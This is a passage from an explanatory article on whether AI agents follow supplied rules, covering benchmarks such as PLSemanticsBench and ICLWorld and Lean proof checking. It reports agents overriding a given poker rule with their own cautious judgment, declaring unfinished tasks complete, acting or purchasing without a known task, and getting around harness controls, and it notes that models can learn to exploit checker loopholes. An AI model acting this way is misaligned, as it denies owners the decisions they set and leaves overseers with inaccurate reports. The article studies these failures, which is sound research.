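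GuideBench, a set of 1,042 decisions under written guidelines, is closer to the work of a refund desk. In one case, a customer asks to cancel an existing booking, and the guideline requires the agent to cancel it and confirm that it has done so. The average pass rate on GuideBench rose from 86.2% to 91.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.3% alone, 92.3% when the guidelines were translated for an external solver, and 95.1% with the harness.

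A check is less effective when it misses other routes to the same result. The team tried 1,628 ways of getting around its controls and found 11 that worked, some of them through other programs that the agent could start. It stopped claiming that its controls prevented those routes and relied on checking the results afterwards. Similarly, a shop's date check on the refund call achieves little if the agent can also send a gift card for the same amount or edit the purchase date.

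Across the seven models, 164 runs still failed with the harness. In 51 of them the agent ran out of attempts to repair its work, and 35 involved something the harness did not enforce. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the binding obligations, which do not cover everything the instructions mean. A model wrote those obligations, and in a preliminary test it recovered 77 of the 81 requirements that people had marked.

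### Accepting only valid steps

With a proof checker, users have to trust much less. Lean is a language in which people or models write mathematical proofs in complete detail, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that as long as the kernel is correct, Lean won't accept a false theorem, even if everything else in it is faulty. If a model writes a bad step, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again, which takes time but keeps the error out of the result.

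Lean can also prove things about programs. If `mayRefund` is a Lean version of the shop's function, this statement covers every late request:

```
theorem no_late_refund : ∀ (days : Nat) (opened : Bool),
  days > 30 → mayRefund days opened = false
```

If the number of days exceeds 30, the function returns false for either condition of the box. A proof covers all possible values, not just the thousands that tests can try.

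In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used this method with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files and the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) on which the results depend. A proof of this size needs exact checking to be usable, because even if each declaration had only an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, the whole proof would have only about a 23% chance of being error-free.

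The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, on four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
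- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through the full proof in under 28 minutes. Checking also doesn't require anyone to understand the argument. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page draft explaining the proof to mathematicians still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

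The checker is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeated arithmetic on whole numbers, got past Lean's kernel and, because of an unrelated bug, a week-old version of an independent checker. De Moura reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a minimal example. Lean now ships with four more checkers (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, which accepted the Riemann proof. Claude also proved that this checker can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent.

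Such bugs matter more when a model looks for them, and reinforcement learning can teach models to exploit loopholes. Breitner, who supervised the work on the new checker, had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

### When the specification is only plausible

Before the model began the Riemann proof, people had agreed on the exact statement to be proved. The same was true when Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents wrote everything else in eleven days. Most tasks lack such a statement. The model may then have to write it too, and if it gets the statement wrong, software can check a great deal of work against the wrong target.

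Readers can miss the gap between what a paper claims and what its code proves, even when nobody has hidden it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 45% came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, warns that AI-generated code must pass several tests before that phrase means much, including whether the code states the right theorem. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the post counts around 38 of 290 theorems for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from that paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could still assume that the proof of the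 conjecture had been checked.

A model can also write a specification that looks right but describes the wrong system. In an article for SIGOPS, the Association for Computing Machinery's operating-systems group, a research team recounts asking Claude for a specification of Etcd. Etcd is a data store that uses a protocol called Raft to keep copies on several machines in agreement. Claude wrote the specification in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. It passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, a program that explores the states a specification allows. But it had almost nothing to do with Etcd's code. Claude had reproduced the specification from the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft.

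The team then built SysMoBench, which gives models the source code of eleven systems and tests the specifications they write. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on agreement with the real system's behaviour and 41% on whether the specification had the properties the system should have.

One failure involved ZooKeeper, whose servers vote to elect a leader. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet's specification instead kept both votes in a set, a pattern common in textbooks. A server that switched candidates would therefore have two votes on record, and a later count could reach a result that is impossible in the real system.

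This looks like the bias towards familiar text that McCoy and colleagues found, except that it affects the specification rather than the answer. If a shop with an unusual rule asked a model to turn a long policy document into code, the model might write the usual rule instead. The program would compile and run without error, a proof checker could confirm its properties, and the payment software would enforce the wrong limit on every request.

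### The reply from formal methods

Researchers in formal methods, the field that specifies and verifies systems mathematically, know that translation is a weak point, so they compare the specification with something the model didn't write. *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* describes asking GPT-4o to model a car's locks. A model checker, which searches through the possible sequences of events, found one in GPT-4o's first version in which the driver left the key inside a locked car. GPT-4o used that sequence to correct the rules, allowing the driver to leave the key only while the door was open and to lock the door only while holding the key or sitting inside. The corrected version passed. The method worked because the required property was much simpler than the system and somebody had thought to state it.

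A specification of existing software can be checked against the running system. The SIGOPS team records what a system does, splits the record into steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after, and tests whether the specification allows each step. This shows when a model has recited a textbook protocol instead of describing the system, and it identifies which action is wrong. The team's own agent, Specula, which reads the code and carries out the whole specification process, reached full scores on the current SysMoBench tasks. That is good evidence that the failures of models working alone can be fixed, although the same team built the agent and the test. A full score covers only the recorded behaviour, and in one run the recordings contained no example of a particular locking action.

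Even when the specification is faithful, the systems around the verified code can still cause errors. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that verified code has to exchange data with databases, parsers and caches that nobody has verified. If a warehouse worker ticks "unopened" for a box with broken tape, a refund function that has been proven correct will still pay out.

A refund policy also has no running system whose behavior could be recorded, because the reference is what the owner intends. But an owner who can't read code can still judge individual cases. Software could compare the 32 programs that fit the one-sentence rule, find requests on which they disagree, and show the owner as few as five of them. The owner's answers would identify one program, which an interpreter could then apply to every customer. They would not determine what to do about a kettle lost on its way back to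 the warehouse, because none of the 32 programs has an input for lost returns.

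## Does a model follow the supplied rule or its habit?

Most checks of an agent can't show whether it follows the supplied rule or its habit, because both usually lead to the same decision. Suppose a shop sets a 29-day limit on returns and its agent applies the more common 30 days. The two limits give different results only for items returned on day 30, so the owner could review hundreds of refunds without seeing a mistake.

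A better test makes the habit and the rule disagree in almost every case. It also supplies the whole rule, so a gap in the instructions can't explain a wrong answer. Researchers can build such a test by redefining a familiar symbol in a programming language, giving a model every rule of the altered language, and asking what a program written in it does.

### Swapping the meanings of familiar signs

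Thimmaiah and colleagues built a benchmark this way, PLSemanticsBench, and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its programs are in C*, a cut-down version of the language C with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else statements and loops. The team wrote the rules of C* in two notations. Each small-step rule describes one tiny calculation, like the addition rules in the miniature language earlier. Rules for the K framework, a system for defining programming languages, rewrite larger pieces of a program at once.

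In the swapped version of the language, plus trades places with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". Take the assignment `x = ((8 / 2) - 3)`. Under the swapped rules "/" multiplies and "-" adds:

```
                        (8 / 2)     then "- 3"
usual rules                4            1
swapped rules             16           19
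only "/" swapped          16           13
only "-" swapped           4            7
```

The last two rows show what a model would get if it applied only one of the two swaps. The same swaps would change the shop's condition from "at most 30 days and unopened" to "at least 30 days or unopened", so the customer with the 34-day-old kettle would get a refund.

A second altered version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in training text. Only the supplied rules give these symbols a meaning. A model that struggles with unfamiliar languages in general should do badly on both altered versions, but its habit conflicts with the rules only in the version with swapped signs. So the difference between the two scores roughly measures how strong the habit is.

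The benchmark has three tasks:

- Predict the final value of every variable.
- List the rules that apply, in order, to code that changes no variable before its last step.
- Write the full trace of a program, with every rule applied and the values of the variables after each step.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested four ordinary models and seven reasoning models. This table shows the percentage of the time that some of them correctly predicted the final values in 162 short programs, which people had adapted from coding exercises. The team had replaced meaningful variable names with random strings to remove hints.

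| Model | Small-step: usual | Small-step: invented | Small-step: swapped | K: usual | K: invented | K: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to reason | 65 | 27 | 3 | 78 | 38 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason | 77 | 48 | 2 | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 89 | 59 | 2 | 88 | 58 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 | 93 | 72 | 21 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 | 98 | 82 | 71 |
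| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 97 |

For the models in the upper rows, this is strong evidence that they followed habit. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 77% of the programs right when they used symbols it had almost never seen, but only 3% when familiar signs had unfamiliar roles. Prompting an ordinary model to reason in steps helped a great deal under the usual rules and not at all under the swapped ones. Without that prompt, Llama got 25% right under the usual small-step rules and 5% under the swapped ones.

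The bottom rows are equally good evidence that a rule in the prompt can override what a model learned about the plus sign from prediction training. Swapping symbols lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by at most three points, and on these programs the model did not do consistently better or worse with swapped symbols than with invented ones.

QwQ got 71% of the swapped programs right with K rules and 7% with small-step rules, although the swaps were the same. The small-step rules worked better for o3-mini. So whether a model follows its habit or the supplied rule can depend heavily on how the rule is written.

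### What happens in longer programs

The benchmark also includes 165 programs that a language model translated from competition solutions, and 165 that a fuzzer generated. A fuzzer is a tool that produces random but valid programs, normally for testing compilers. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with small-step rules:

| Programs | Median lines | Median steps when run | Usual | Invented | Swapped |
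|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by people | 19 | 20 | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Translated by a model | 106 | 180 | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| Generated by a fuzzer | 794 | 190 | 69% | 47% | 39% |

With K rules, the last figure was 26%. Thimmaiah and colleagues summarize the benchmark by saying that accuracy of up to 90% falls by as much as 40 to 60 points under altered meanings and greater complexity. Some models fell further, as the first table shows.

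Gemini's near-perfect score on short programs therefore didn't mean that it had permanently dropped the habit. It may slip back in long programs because they use the swapped signs more often, and each use is another chance for error. It may also lose track of the rules when thousands of tokens of code follow them. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the accuracy figures alone.

The number of steps can't fully explain the low scores on fuzzer programs. They take about as many steps to run as the translated programs, but Gemini scored 25 points lower on them even under the usual rules. However, fuzzer programs are much longer, with a median of 9,183 tokens against 538, and their variables depend on one another in far more complicated ways.

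Program length also doesn't explain the extra drop in performance from swapping. The swapped programs have the same median number of tokens as the originals. In the fuzzer set, the programs with invented symbols have about twice as many tokens, because models split the rare letters into several tokens, but Gemini still did better on them than on the swapped programs.

Unfamiliar notation is a more plausible alternative explanation, and the team checked for it in advance. They asked models to match a rule to one of five descriptions, or a description to one of five rules. Most models were nearly perfect under all three versions of the language. This shows that they could read one rule at a time, but not that they could use dozens together. QwQ's scores also suggest that the notation still mattered.

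### Naming a rule and writing a full trace

Swapping lowered scores much less when models only had to name the rules. With small-step rules, QwQ lost five points on this task and 91 on predicting final values. Thimmaiah and colleagues take even the smaller losses as a sign of habit. But a model can find the rule for "+" by looking for a plus sign, without subtracting anything, so this task is a weaker test of the habit.

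The benchmark's most quoted number comes from the full traces. Only four models wrote any trace entirely correctly, and the best result was 35%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is little evidence of habit, because Gemini scored 35% under the swapped and invented versions and 32% under the usual rules. A trace counts as wrong if a single rule or value in it is wrong, so the task mainly measures whether a model can write a long, exact record. Failing at that would be a serious weakness in an agent, but a different one from following habit over the supplied rule.

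### Is the program valid?

Some of the team went on to test whether models would do better if they had to write almost nothing. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), the task, called PrEx, is to decide whether a C* program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it violates. The team took 491 valid programs and made five broken copies of each, with one error per copy: a division by zero, a remainder after dividing by zero, an undeclared variable, or a `break` or `continue` outside a loop. Guessing scores 16% to 18%. The team also chose invented symbols that each take up one token, so that using them wouldn't make the programs longer.

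The short answers helped, but altered rules still caused large losses. On the short programs adapted by people, swapping the signs in the small-step version lowered DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's score from 98% to 71%. Some of the remaining errors were clerical. For one five-line program, the same model correctly explained that the code tried to compute a remainder with zero as the divisor, but it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer was marked wrong.

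Across all models and both notations, the median loss on these programs was 19 points with swapped signs and 32 with invented symbols. This difference need not contradict PLSemanticsBench, because the swap barely affects this task. Of the five errors, only division by zero involves a sign whose meaning changed (`3045 * 0` is now the error, and `3045 / 0` is harmless). A model that ignored the swap completely could still recognise the other four errors and nearly all the valid programs, which together make up 83% of the test.

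No model scored above 81% on the short programs with swapped signs, including those that scored 99% under the usual rules. These scores are about what we would expect if the models had applied the usual rules despite the swap. Marinov and colleagues also found that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swapped rules, and they suspect a bias towards ordinary division. The invented symbols, unlike the swap, also replaced `break` and `continue`, and accuracy fell most on errors involving those words. This probably explains why the ranking reversed.

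So PrEx supports the earlier result more than its averages suggest, at least for the open models it covered, all of which have at most 32 billion parameters. It also weakens two rival explanations, because the models had to write only a verdict and the invented symbols added no tokens.

### A rule that no habit opposes

A model can also fail to carry out a rule that doesn't conflict with its habits. Counting is about the simplest case, because the rule is to add one for every item and ordinary text contains no competing pattern. Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan of Stanford University measured how far models can count.

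In the current version of the test, from Dai and Fan's *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a model without tools must count how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and answer with a single whole number. Software tries every length once, starting from one, and accepts only the exact number. The counting capacity is the length τ that best divides the results into two groups, with accuracy above one half up to τ and below one half beyond it, so an occasional error on a short sequence doesn't determine the capacity.

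The team measured 205 models. Every model with a clear result lost count somewhere, at a median of 50 items and at most 627.

| Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 |

Measurements of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences in the table mean little. Accuracy drops suddenly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity.

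Two details suggest that the models don't count the way a program does. A program would count any symbol equally well, but in one comparison Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters and only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Also, beyond their limit, models often answered with round numbers or were off by a round amount. In one scan, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its limit were exactly 100 too low. The round-number answers recall the sensitivity to likely answers that McCoy and colleagues found. Still, across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity, while the way of writing the sequence accounted for only 6%.

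Reasoning in steps greatly helped ordinary models under the usual rules of C*, but it made no difference to the typical model here. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They argue that a written note helps only if the model can find its place again. The note "50 so far" is useless if the fiftieth "a" looks like all the others. When a task's intermediate results had names, three of the models they tested could get several times further than they could when counting.

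Dai and Fan have changed their interpretation of these results since the test first appeared. In May 2026, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, they concluded that models use up a limited supply of internal states, after which "the illusion of rule following disappears". In the later paper, they treat counting as a possible test of a narrower ability, keeping a running summary that no single token records. They say they haven't shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long-running work. They found that models with a higher capacity tend to complete longer tasks in tests by the evaluation organisation METR, even after allowing for general capability, but this result is based on 24 models and came from a search through 66 benchmarks.

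The evidence fits the narrower reading better. Two models that only had to copy the sequence also began to make mistakes after a few hundred items, so part of the difficulty is reading long runs of identical text, whatever the rule. In six open models, the early layers still carried a weakened signal of the count after the answers had gone wrong, but the later layers no longer turned it into the right number.

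The test has limited practical relevance for a refund agent. Real orders have order numbers, which help the agent keep its place in a way the letters don't, and an agent that can run code can count identical lines in a log with one command. But the test does show that a model can follow a rule correctly, have no habit that conflicts with it, and still start making mistakes past a certain length, even though nobody gave it a length limit.

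### Training on pairs that differ in one clause

If models rely on habit, developers could train them on cases where small differences matter. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tried this in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* with Certo, a small model based on Qwen3-4B. Certo reads a situation and the rules that govern it, and scores each possible action instead of writing text.

The training data came in pairs. For example, a policy might be to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline, and deny it if so. One request in the pair is within the deadline and the other is past it, but everything else is identical, including the list of actions. A model that ignores the deadline will choose the same action both times and get exactly one right, so the stricter measure is how often a model gets both right.

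Certo got both right in 30% of 150 new pairs before this training and in 98.7% afterwards. A second training run reached 100%. Certo also did well on rewordings it hadn't seen and partly succeeded on new types of rule.

Rajput and colleagues still decline to call this rule-following. The two halves of a pair present different situations under the same rule, so a model could get both right without consulting the policy, just by learning that "past the deadline" goes with "deny". To rule this out, they propose a test, which they haven't yet run, that changes only the rule while keeping the situation and the actions fixed, then compares the results with those for a deleted rule and a shuffled one.

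For a refund agent, the existing test would compare returns on day 28 and day 34 under the same 30-day policy. The missing test would give the agent the same day-34 return under a 30-day policy, a 40-day policy and no policy. An agent that refuses the return in all three cases is following a learned habit about late returns rather than the policy it was given.

Results on real rules give reason for caution. On 36 short questions drawn from insurance, policy and contract texts, Certo chose the right action 50% of the time both before and after the training. A slower version, which reads the rules and each possible action together instead of encoding the actions separately, got 86%. The experiment shows that a model can quickly learn to notice the clause that matters in a familiar kind of case. It is not yet known whether that carries over to a text-generating agent with an unfamiliar policy.

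### A repeat that would settle the matter

All 11 models in PLSemanticsBench predate 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already nearly closed the gap on short programs, and newer models may have closed it on long ones. To find out, researchers would need to rerun the swapped-sign test, with a few changes, on the strongest current models.

The programs should be long enough that the models make some mistakes under the usual rules, because a perfect score on a 19-line program leaves no mistakes to compare. The swaps should be new for every program, with "+" meaning multiplication in one and remainder in the next, because PLSemanticsBench has been public since October 2025 and a model could have learned its swaps in training. The invented symbols should take one token each, as they do in PrEx. The models should also work without tools, because an agent that can run code could write an interpreter from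 the supplied rules and run the programs with it. That would be sensible for an agent, but it wouldn't test whether the model follows the rules when it works through a program itself.

Some runs should leave out the altered rules, as Rajput and colleagues suggest. If a model still gives the answers that the altered rules require, it didn't get those answers from the rules.

Finally, the researchers should sort the wrong answers by likely cause. For `x = ((8 / 2) - 3)` under the original swaps, an answer of 1 means that the model used the old meaning of both signs, and 7 or 13 means that it used the old meaning of only one. An answer of 18 is more likely an arithmetic mistake. If swapped signs reduce accuracy no more than invented ones do, and the wrong answers don't cluster around the old meanings, then habit no longer has a detectable effect on a model given the full rule. If swapped signs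 still reduce accuracy more and the errors do cluster there, habit is still affecting the model's answers.

Even that second result wouldn't show that next-token prediction causes the habit. Developers also use reinforcement learning on ordinary code, where treating "+" as addition earns the reward, so this later training could reinforce the same habit. Testing versions of one model saved at different points in training would help separate the two effects. If the gap changes during reinforcement learning, growth would mean that this training is strengthening the habit, and shrinkage that it is overcoming it.

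## Why agents break rules they can state

A refund agent might correctly explain that the limit is 30 days and then refund a kettle on day 34. Clearer wording should help if the agent misunderstood the policy, but if it understood the policy and paid anyway, rewording may not help much, and the owner needs to find out what went wrong between reading the rule and issuing the refund.

### One task under three rules

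Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, tested both possibilities on the same tasks. Their benchmark has 110 computer tasks and 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Each task has one goal and three alternative rules for reaching it. In one task, the agent has to tidy the song titles in a music library. Depending on the rule, it must put them in capitals, in lower case, or in lower case with only the last letter capitalised. Because the goal and starting situation don't change, an agent that acts on a fixed habit can satisfy at most one of the three rules. Rajput and colleagues had proposed this kind of test.

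The agent gets the rule either as text or as a video of a person applying it. Before the agent acts, the team asks a separate copy of the session a multiple-choice question about the rule, so the answer can't influence the run. Software then checks whether the final state complies with the rule. In a control condition, the agent gets the goal but no rule.

With one rule per task, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 82% of the computer tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 76%. None of the three models tested in the control succeeded on more than 8%, so success depended on the rule. The team also ran these three models under all three rules on 37 of the computer tasks, using video. The table shows how many each model solved.

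| Model | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 | 18 | 28 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Astra satisfied all three rules on only 38% of the tasks, half its success rate under rule C. Most of the drop comes from rules A and B being harder for Astra than rule C, so it doesn't show that Astra followed rules at random. Astra solved 18 tasks under rule A, so it could have solved at most 18 under all three, and it solved 14.

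The rest of the task was the same, so apart from chance variation between runs, something about the rules themselves must have made some harder to follow. Some went against habit. Agents labelling the difficulty of programming problems followed a rule based on the number of examples on the screen more often than one based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. Other rules took more work. In Minesweeper, finding the safe cell with the lowest sum of neighbouring clues is harder than choosing the one nearest a corner. The scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

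### Knowing the rule without being able to carry it out

Astra answered 98% of the questions about robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the matching runs. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every question correctly and completed 6%. Most of these gaps probably have a simpler explanation than knowing a rule and not following it, although they look like extreme cases of that.

In one run, Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a set colour order. It identified the order, picked up the right first block and lowered it into the box, but the block didn't settle into its cell. Astra tried several times to grasp it again, then gave up and reported that it couldn't correct the position. This failure is better described as poor control of the robot than as rule-breaking, since Astra was trying to follow the order. About three quarters of Astra's failed robot runs ended with it giving up. Claude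 Opus 5.5 more often declared an unfinished task complete, which Liu, Li and colleagues attribute to misreading the camera images.

The computer tasks are better evidence about rule-following, because clicking and typing are much easier for these models. Astra answered 97% of the rule questions for these tasks and succeeded in 58% of the matching runs. But many of the tasks are long workflows in which the rule applies to a single step. With text rules, Astra's success fell from 89% on easy tasks to 51% on hard ones. About 27% of its failed computer runs earned partial credit for applying the rule correctly to at least some of the work. The others earned nothing, which could mean that Astra broke the rule or that it never reached the step where the rule applied.

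A multiple-choice question is also an easy test of understanding, because an agent can pick "30 days" from a list without being able to count the days on an order. So the 39-point gap on computer tasks is an upper limit on deliberate or careless rule-breaking, and the true figure is probably much lower.

### A rule stated and then overridden

To see a model depart from a rule that it has understood, researchers need to check each step of its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, did this with poker. The agent had to write four labelled lines before each move, giving its equity (its estimated chance of winning the hand), the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The pot odds are

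cost of calling ÷ (pot + cost of calling)

so calling a bet of 10 chips with 50 already in the pot gives 10/60, or about 0.167. The rule was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and copied out the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. Haiku called instead, replacing the comparison with its own judgment that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength".

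Haiku did this in about 11% of its decisions. These overrides made up a third of the errors Wang could classify, and the rest came from poor estimates of equity or from hands close to the threshold. Difficulty with arithmetic probably doesn't explain the overrides, because in 72% of them the equity Haiku had written down was more than 0.10 above the threshold for raising.

In 99.5% of the overrides, Haiku chose a more cautious action than the rule required. This is partly a result of the test's design, since raising is the boldest move and every departure from it counts as cautious. But Haiku's explanations also suggest caution, with phrases such as "a weak hand".

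Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without second-guessing it or adding caveats about the quality of the hand. In a direct comparison, this instruction cut overrides from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, which is good evidence that Haiku could have followed the rule in many of the cases where it didn't. The rule is crude, and some of the overrides may have been good poker, but a shop owner who sets a 30-day limit has the same problem if the agent makes an exception for a customer it thinks deserves better.

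DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, overrode its stated rule less often than Haiku, in about 3% of decisions. Only 62% of its responses contained the labelled answers, so this figure is less certain than Haiku's, but the difference is large. DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors came mostly from bad estimates of equity and from close hands, so an instruction to be mechanical would address only a small part of the problem.

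Once a model had written its decision, it almost always carried it out. The decision and the action disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. An earlier method, which used software to guess the decision from Haiku's free-form reasoning, put the disagreement at 26%. Most of that was measurement error, because a player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the software can pick the wrong one. Studies that infer a model's intentions from free-form reasoning can therefore find a gap between words and actions where there is hardly any.

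### When the situation suggests the next action

Haiku considered the rule before departing from it, but a model can also choose an action with little use of its instructions if the situation makes one next step look obvious. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* by replacing the task with "xxxx". They left everything else in place, including the record of earlier actions and the current screen, and told the model that it could ask a question instead of acting.

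The study used 400 moments from three simulated environments: a household, a set of school science experiments and an online shop. Asking what the task was would often have been sensible, but GPT-5.6 Sol instead took an action in 81% of its responses in the household, 37% in the science experiments and 95% in the shop. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the recent history pointed to a specific next step, such as opening a cupboard after carrying an object to it, compared with 29% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

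Some of these actions were reasonable, since looking inside a cupboard does no harm and earlier actions can give real clues about the goal. Buying something is harder to defend. In one example, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had told it the goal, but inferred from its own selection of grey curtains that grey must have been a requirement, because "otherwise why click it?", and bought them. Recognising the problem often did not stop DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash either, which acknowledged in 920 of its 960 actions in the shop that it lacked the task requirements.

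Liu, Lin and colleagues suggest that agents break rules they can state because they are trained on demonstrations. Suppose a demonstration shows a shopper choosing a size and a colour, then pressing "buy". A model can predict the last step by checking the product against the request, or from the pattern that people usually buy after choosing the options. Both methods reduce the training loss, but only the first requires reading the request. This resembles the shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan found in the star graphs, where a model could predict the next number in the path from the earlier ones, without using the goal.

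To test the explanation, the team fine-tuned seven open models on demonstrations that always included the full task. As training progressed, the models generally gave less attention to the words of the task and more to the current screen. Attention is the weight the network gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Low attention to the task doesn't prove that a model is ignoring it, because later tokens can carry the same information. The team therefore also changed the task while keeping the situation fixed, such as by asking for a red product on a page where the demonstrator had chosen blue. In most settings, later versions of a model were more likely to repeat the demonstrator's choice despite the new task.

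Training a model to restate the task before acting didn't solve the problem. One model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding into a drawer. An agent told to repeat the refund policy before every decision might fail in the same way.

The remedy that the team tested makes the task matter to the training loss. For each demonstration, software calculates the model's average loss on the recorded response twice, once with the real task (L) and once with a similar but different task (L′). The ratio L′/L measures how much the task matters to the prediction. If training reduces this ratio below its starting value, the model receives an extra penalty of

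0.3 × (ln starting ratio − ln current ratio)

For example, suppose L is 1.0 and L′ is 1.5 before fine-tuning, a ratio of 1.5. After some training, L has fallen to 0.20 and L′ to 0.22, a ratio of 1.1. The loss on the real task has fallen by 80%, which would be pure progress by the standard of ordinary training. But the model now assigns the recorded response nearly as high a probability under the wrong task as under the real one, so the penalty is 0.3 × (0.405 − 0.095), or about 0.09.

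On task types not in the training data, the penalty raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B also repeated unsuitable actions less often. In a check on Qwen3-8B, the replacement task had to be similar to the original, since unrelated tasks gave little or no benefit. For a refund agent, useful pairs would therefore have the same customer and records but slightly different policies.

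These are modest gains on small models, and most experiments used training on demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning. A limited reinforcement learning test on one 4-billion-parameter model showed the same decline in attention to the task. The result with "xxxx" shows that a current model can act without a usable task, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol acquired the habit the way the smaller models did.

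### When the choice forms

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how a choice develops while a model is reasoning. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and showed it the whole grid before each move. In three examples, the model walked into a wall but correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. Three examples can't show how common this is, and the correct answers don't prove that the model was using the information when it moved.

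The team also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a direction immediately. The forced choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The text explicitly announced a choice in 753 decisions, and in all but one of these, the forced choice had settled before the announcement, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

Changes in the model's choice also rarely coincided with changes in the accuracy of what it reported about the grid. In the decisions where the team also asked about the model's surroundings, the forced choice changed 682 times, but at least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six of its answers remained correct. A more accurate description of the situation would probably not prevent failures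 like these.

But the written reasoning did influence what the model chose. When the team added a sentence claiming that the second-choice direction was correct, the model always switched if it had been less than 70% sure, and switched 62.5% of the time even when it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in under 10% of cases. A phrase such as "marginal strength" may be an excuse for a choice the model has already made, but it can also push the model toward that choice. Wang's instruction discouraged the model from writing such phrases, which helps explain why it worked.

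The team also used information decoded from the model's internal activity to estimate how much value each move lost compared with the best available move. The average loss was 0.47 before reasoning and 0.27 afterwards, so reasoning seemed to make the moves more consistent with that information. The estimate is rough because it relies on preferences inferred from the model's own moves, and those preferences correctly predicted only 45% of new moves, with four directions to choose from.

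### Promising a procedure and skipping it

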